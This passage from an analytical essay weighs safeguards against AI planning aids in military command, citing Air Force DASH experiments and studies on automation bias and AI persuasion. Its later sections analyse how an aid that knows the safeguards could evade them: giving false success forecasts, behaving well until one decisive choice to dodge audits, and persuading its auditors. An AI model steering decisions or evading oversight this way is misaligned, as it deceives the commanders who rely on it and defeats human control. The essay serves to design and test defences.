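A better rule is to reserve at least one place on the final list for each generator's first choice. In the three-aid example, the commander would then see C and A. The rule also stops one aid from crowding out the others by submitting hundreds of plans. It works less well if there are many generators, or if the headquarters can't tell whether two of them are copies of the same model.

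Someone still has to decide which plans are duplicates. Someone who favours C could call A a minor variant of it and keep only C. A person or simple program that had no part in generating the plans should therefore merge the lists, and should combine two plans only if they use the same forces, route and timing. The original lists should stay available so that an officer can check what was removed.

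## Which safeguards can be used when time is short?

Merging lists takes staff time, as does almost every other safeguard that brings people into the decision. How much time they have depends partly on how fast the aid works. The best public evidence on this comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which software teams build AI planning tools and military crews test them in simulated battles.

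### How fast the options arrive

In the second sprint, in July 2025, the tools had to find the best available weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that they made recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds.

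A crew taking the problems one at a time would have three minutes for each. At 30 seconds per solution, someone could read six of the 300. Reading them all would take two and a half hours per problem, so in practice the software's ranking determines what the crew considers. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), one participant said the whole idea was to produce options that crews would not have thought of. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Without that training, he might not notice if a list left out a naval or space option.

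According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the team behind the sprints said AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he added that not all the AI plans were viable, and the mistakes were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for use in cloudy weather. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, and officials said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90%.

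The third sprint, that autumn, covered complete courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced them in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force, and the official accounts do not explain how evaluators judged viability. The speed figures for the second sprint are also inconsistent. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. Officials reported 30 times as many options, but ten plans is only about three times as many as three. These figures may come from different tests.

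The comparison in the third sprint also gave the machines an advantage, because it set the best of several tools against typical human performance on problems that the organisers had deliberately made unfamiliar. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the company behind the 97% figure had cleaned up all the briefing data for its software. None of the tools was ready for operational use. People simulated the weather by announcing events such as airfield closures, so the 97% figure doesn't show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

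The published results also give no figure for how often a tool left out a better plan than those it listed.

### How time pressure changes the use of advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 online participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, using rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants had timers on their screens. Some saw the recommendation immediately, while others saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change.

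| | Followed a wrong or second-best recommendation | Seconds per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, recommendation first | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Timer, recommendation first | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 76% |

Timers made people follow bad advice more often if they saw the AI's recommendation before answering. Answering first reduced this significantly only when there was a timer, so the procedure seems to matter most when people are in a hurry. It added 14 seconds per puzzle, which lowers the number of puzzles solved in 20 minutes from about 29 to about 22. Scores did not differ significantly, partly because the AI was usually right.

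Time pressure also made pathology experts rely more on an AI's estimates in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). The 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with the AI's estimate, and judged half the images against a timer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), a companion paper, describes the timer as a ten-second countdown. Time pressure also seemed to weaken the experts' tendency to favour advice that matched their own earlier mistakes.

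Spending more time thinking does not guarantee better use of advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people rely more on AI advice and lowered their accuracy. People who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision, but this pressure also lowered accuracy.

Working alone first looks less helpful in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated water. They had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. The essays earned points for valid arguments and use of sources, and lost points for errors.

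| Access to a chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had to wait for the chatbot did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, those who had to wait did better, although the differences between individual groups were not significant. The researchers found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the experiment shows how working alone first affects performance when the chatbot is accurate, but not how well it protects people against a chatbot that steers their decisions.

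The puzzle and essay results may differ because the first step took up different shares of the available time. A first answer to a puzzle took less than a minute, whereas the essay writers spent more than six of their ten minutes without the chatbot. A hurried commander should therefore write down one line, such as "block the road", before opening the aid's list, and leave the full plan for later. It is uncertain whether this works for trained staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

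### When the work gets done

The safeguards differ greatly in how much they delay the decision itself. The times below are rough, and several have no measurement behind them.

| When | Safeguard | Delay to the decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Criteria and weights | Under a minute to look up | Estimate (listing objectives took about 15 minutes in an experiment) |
| Beforehand | Choosing generators, testing the aid on past cases | None | Preparation might take weeks; no measurement |
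| Automatically | Shuffling, fixed table format | Under a second | Estimate |
| Automatically | Second generator | Under a minute if both run at once | Third DASH sprint |
| By people, in the moment | One-line option of their own | About a minute | Estimate |
| By people, in the moment | Full plan of their own | 5 to 19 minutes | Second and third DASH sprints |
| By people, in the moment | Debate between two AIs | About 11 minutes | Experiment on COVID-19 claims |
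| By people, in the moment | Red team that proposes an alternative | Half an hour to several hours | Estimate; no measurement |
| By people, in the moment | Full Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | An hour or more | Estimate; no measurement |
| Afterwards | Audit of rejected plans | None | Estimate of two minutes per plan for the auditors |

Preparation is the most useful safeguard when only minutes are available. For the same reason, US regulators rely on oversight of the software itself for urgent medical uses. Preparation can also make automatic safeguards more effective. If criteria and weights are recorded in advance, separate software could score all 300 solutions to a problem in the time it takes an officer to read one. It could also apply simple rules, such as rejecting infrared sensors in heavy cloud. But somebody has to foresee what kind of decision will come up, and criteria written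 for an air raid may not suit an evacuation.

The Air Force already has some of what it needs to run a second generator. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a government-owned program, used in a 2026 sprint, that lets competing companies' tools plug into the same system. A headquarters could use such a program to send each problem to two generators and show the crew the first choice of each, so the crew would read two plans instead of 600. Henley gives no speed or accuracy figures, and the sprint did not test whether a second tool finds options the first one missed.

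Both generators should start from the original data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a May 2026 experiment in which the Air Force linked three tools from different teams. One identified what was happening, another matched weapons and other assets to the situation, and the last generated courses of action. If two planning tools relied on the same first tool, they would share its mistakes.

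Safeguards that people carry out in the moment are the first to be skipped when time is short, and they may also be less reliable then. If 48% of hurried human plans are viable, an officer's own plan is about as likely to fail as to work. Three officers writing separately would produce at least one viable plan 86% of the time, provided their mistakes were unrelated. They could also write one line each and have a second generator work out the details, which would take minutes instead of a quarter of an hour. The second generator might develop the idea badly, so each officer should check that the result still follows the original line.

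The aid also saves time that the staff could spend on checks, but a headquarters that wants this will have to reserve the time. If the aid drafts plans in one minute instead of 19, the staff have 18 minutes to debate or write a plan of their own and can still decide as early as before. In the May 2026 experiment, the crews used the saved time for more work. One officer said a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time.

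### Does the enemy set the pace?

Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as saying that the Pentagon's joint command plan "demands that we make better, timelier decisions". The military argument is that an enemy who plans in a minute can act while a slower side is still checking its list of options. This is hard to dispute when a missile is incoming, because even a good plan is useless if it arrives after impact.

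The DASH results do not show how many decisions are like that. The organisers set the one-hour limit and put the crews under stress to make the exercise realistic. Many other command decisions, such as how to resupply a unit tomorrow or where to attack next week, allow hours or days. A commander loses little by spending 20 more minutes on a check, which may be shorter than the wait for fuel, crews or daylight.

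Faster plan generation may also shorten the whole process less than it appears to. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would reduce the total from 247 minutes to 229, or by 7%. The Air Force is automating other steps too, so the time saved will probably grow, but until then a ten-minute check adds little to the total.

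A commander can compare the cost of waiting with the likely benefit of a check. Suppose a check takes *t* minutes and each minute of delay makes the eventual plan worth *c* points less. If the check has a probability *q* of finding a plan that is better by *g* points, it is worth doing when

*qg* > *ct*.

In the four-plan example, finding A instead of C gains 35 points. If a 19-minute search has a 20% chance of finding A, the expected gain is 7 points, so the search is worthwhile if each minute of delay loses less than about 0.37 points. A one-minute check with the same chance of finding A would be worthwhile at a loss of up to 7 points per minute. These numbers will be guesses, but someone other than the aid should make them, because the commander could be led to skip every check if the aid exaggerates the urgency.

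### Slowing only irreversible choices

A rule could require the slower safeguards only for irreversible choices. An officer could move a surveillance aircraft at once, but a strike near a town would need an independent option and a second officer's review. The staff would list the irreversible actions beforehand, without input from the decision aid, so that nobody has to argue during a battle about which actions qualify.

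People still have to carry out such a rule. If two of the 20 problems in an hour are irreversible and each needs a 19-minute check, the checks take 38 minutes. A single crew would then have 22 minutes for the other 18 problems, or about 73 seconds each. A separate team should therefore handle the slow cases.

No published experiment appears to have tested a rule of this kind. The closest evidence is an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues of participants who worked against a timer and received a random mix of help. Among the half who most often followed bad advice, answering before seeing the advice raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% but made little difference on easy ones. The other participants did about as well either way. Slowing only the hard decisions can therefore bring much of the benefit of slowing all of them. It is unknown whether slowing only the irreversible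 decisions would work as well, since those aren't always the hard ones.

Waiting can be irreversible too. If a convoy will soon be out of reach, delaying the strike means losing the chance to stop it, so the rule needs an exception based on the consequences of delay. Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible commitment. Sending the only refuelling aircraft to support plan C may rule out plan A for the rest of the day, even though the order could be cancelled at any time.

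If the deadline allows, the commander can start with a step that keeps several plans possible, such as fuelling aircraft without assigning them a target, while the staff look for alternatives. The rule should also state what happens if time runs out before the check is finished. The default for a strike might be to hold fire unless the commander records why waiting would be worse, while for missile defence it might be to fire, because doing nothing usually causes more harm in that case.

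## Which safeguards could a capable aid still get around?

Each safeguard depends on an assumption, so it can fail even when people have time to carry it out. A flawed aid may break that assumption by accident, while an aid that knows about the safeguard may break it consistently.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Would a merely flawed aid break it? | Could an aid that knows the safeguard break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
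| Several options instead of one | The extra options are real alternatives | Sometimes, if it searches narrowly | Yes |
| Shuffling | The right options are on the list | Sometimes | Yes |
| Fixed criteria and weights | The scores are honest and accurate | Often, through faulty data | Yes, if it supplies the scores |
| Staff's own options | The staff can think of a good plan and compare it fairly | Only if it distorts the comparison | Partly, by influencing the comparison |
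| Log of rejected options | The aid generated the good options | Sometimes | Yes |
| Red team | The team has its own facts | Yes, if the team reads only the aid's briefing | Yes, in the same case |
| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | The hypotheses and evidence are complete | Sometimes | Yes, if it supplies either |
| Opposing AI | The opponent is about as able and has the facts | Sometimes, if the two share errors | Yes, if it is much stronger |
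| Competing generators | The generators have independent aims and errors | Often, because models share errors | Perhaps (whether capable systems would collude is disputed) |
| Audit of past decisions | Past behaviour is a guide to the next decision | Rarely, if conditions stay similar | Yes, if it seldom steers |

These answers are judgments because most experiments on safeguards used aids that did not adapt to them. An aid with information about a safeguard can steer decisions most where the safeguard depends on something the aid supplies, such as scores. Blocking one way of steering can also leave others open. Airlines, for example, kept an advantage from their booking systems after federal rules covered the order in which flights were listed.

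### When the aid also supplies the forecasts

Most of these safeguards also depend on the decision maker being able to judge the listed options. But a commander usually judges a plan by its expected results, and those expectations may come from the aid. The aid can then steer the choice without omitting any options.

Suppose the commander judges plans only by their chance of success, so a worth of 90 means a 90% chance. The aid lists all four plans but gives false forecasts for two of them:

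| Plan | Real chance of success | Aid's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 55% | 75% |
| D | 40% | 40% |

The commander picks C and loses 35 points, despite having fixed the criterion in advance. Shuffling the list would not change the result, and a log of rejected plans would show no omission. Even if an officer had thought of A independently, the aid's forecast would still have ranked it third.

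It takes many results to reveal errors in such forecasts. One failure of C is weak evidence, because the forecast allowed a 25% chance of it. Over 20 such decisions, the forecasts imply 15 successes, while the real rate gives about 11. If the 75% forecasts were accurate, there would be only about a 4% chance of 11 or fewer successes, so the headquarters would have good reason for suspicion by then. The forecast for A is harder to check because nobody carries A out.

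People may not notice bad advice if they never see the correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the last discussion of one experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence. For some participants, the AI had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. It still persuaded them 21% of the time if they had seen the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they had not. Without this feedback, an AI that had been right four times was no more persuasive than one that had been wrong four times.

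Feedback can also build trust that an aid may later exploit. In another of the experiments, participants always saw the correct answers. An AI that had been right four times out of four won the final argument 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right twice. But both argued for a false answer in about half of those final arguments.

### Facts that do not come from the aid

Shuffling, fixed weights and logs of rejected plans add no facts to the decision, and a plan written by the staff adds only an option. Red teams, assumption checks, opposing AIs and second generators can add facts only if they use data that did not come through the aid.

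Someone also has to turn those facts into forecasts. A headquarters could use a second system with its own data to forecast the results of every plan on the first aid's list. If the second system gave plan A a 90% chance of success, the staff could use the 30-point disagreement to decide where to spend their limited time. They could compare the two sets of forecasts in seconds, but agreement would be weak evidence if both systems made the same errors.

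References supplied by the aid are not an independent source, even when they are real. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw support for the AI's answer in at least one source kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who judged that none of the sources supported it.

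The researchers had few cases, did not assign supportive sources at random, and did not instruct the AI to mislead anyone. But the result suggests that asking an aid for evidence can make its mistakes more convincing, so a checker should find some of the evidence without the aid's help.

Listening carefully to the aid's arguments is a poor substitute for outside facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, but a commander would need the correction before giving the order.

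### How persuasive is AI?

The strongest evidence of AI's persuasive power comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Each persuader tried to move the other person towards an assigned position, and the researchers compared the effect with that of a non-political conversation. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also increased real donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, again compared with the non-political conversation.

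The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its effect fell by about four points and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A headquarters could therefore limit the length of the aid's briefings, which would take no extra time. The limit would weaken the persuasion but not remove it, and could also cut useful facts. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so readers were not filtering out the false ones.

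Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

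The two results are compatible because a chatbot can be very persuasive in a conversation about a policy and still have few chances to start one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

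That reassurance does not carry over well to a headquarters, where the commander always consults the aid about the very decision it might steer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this fading offers little protection when a commander may act on a recommendation within minutes.

Other differences make professionals harder to steer. They often know the subject, answer for the result and have colleagues who can object. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). But knowledge does not fully protect people. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3% to 24.8%.

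Real stakes may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how they split it. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did change donations, but it had instructions to raise money and participants had only £1 to give.

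A model's influence also depends on the subject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and found that its influence differed between finance, health and public policy, and that it was generally more effective in finance than in health. Results on political opinions therefore may not apply to military or medical decisions, and none of these persuasion experiments tested trained officers choosing between plans.

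### Fifty decisions or one

An audit that rarely catches steering can still be useful if the aid steers often. Suppose each steered decision has a 5% chance of being caught, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of *n* is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Steered decisions | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

An aid that steers 50 supply decisions will probably be caught, but an aid that behaves well 49 times and steers only the decision to attack has a 5% chance of being caught.

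The risk of being caught might also discourage steering, if the aid's behaviour responds to such risks. In the four-plan example, getting C chosen instead of A raises the aid's score by 90. With a 5% chance of being caught afterwards, the penalty would have to exceed 1,800 points for steering to lower the aid's expected score, which is as much as it would gain by steering 20 more such decisions. Losing the headquarters' trust could be a penalty of that size if the aid would otherwise work there for a long time, but not if the outcome depends on a single choice.

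Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on important decisions. Suppose they review one decision in ten and recognise steering half the time, so they catch 5% of it. If they reviewed every major decision, they would catch 50% of the steering in those decisions. To protect a single decisive choice, they would have to finish the review before anyone acts on it.

As with sampling rejected plans, the 92% figure assumes that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. Auditors also need to know what to look for, and counting manipulative phrases is not enough. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, 8.8% of replies contained manipulative cues when the model had only a hidden goal, and 30.3% did when it was explicitly told to manipulate, but the explicit instructions did not make it significantly more persuasive. Auditors should therefore also measure what people chose and how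 much they lost.

### Can any procedure hold against a much more capable adviser?

Sceptics doubt that safeguards would hold against a much more capable adviser. People have to design each procedure, carry it out and interpret the results, and the adviser might anticipate their mistakes at every stage. It needs to find only one weakness they have missed. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives could persuade the people who audit them. If so, adding another human reviewer may not help, because the system could persuade that reviewer too.

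One reply is that a safeguard can be worthwhile without making steering impossible, as long as it makes steering difficult, rare or detectable. In the four-plan example, the commander's own plan cut the loss from 35 points to 20 even though it did not expose the aid. Greater capability also does not automatically give an aid access to everything. It may argue persuasively that a bridge is closed, but an engineer standing on the bridge can see that it is open and tell the commander, unless the aid also controls how that report is delivered.

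*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this reply. In its experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface identified and explained manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective, a much better result than sponsorship labels achieved with the e-book shoppers. But every participant had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would make people reject honest advice. A headquarters would also need software that could detect incentives nobody had specified in advance.

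Researchers could test the dispute more directly by instructing an aid to steer officers towards an inferior plan in a simulation, rather than waiting for it to do so unprompted. They would tell the aid exactly which safeguards are in place and measure how much value the officers' decisions lose. A second group would use the same aid without the safeguards, and a third would use an honest aid with them, to measure the harm from false alarms.

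Repeating the test with increasingly strong models would be more informative than any single result. The sceptics' case would be stronger if losses kept growing while the safeguards and officers stayed the same, especially if independent facts stopped helping. The reply would be stronger if losses stayed low and auditors kept catching the steering, even with aids that knew the procedure. Neither result would show what happens with an adviser far more capable than any the researchers could test.
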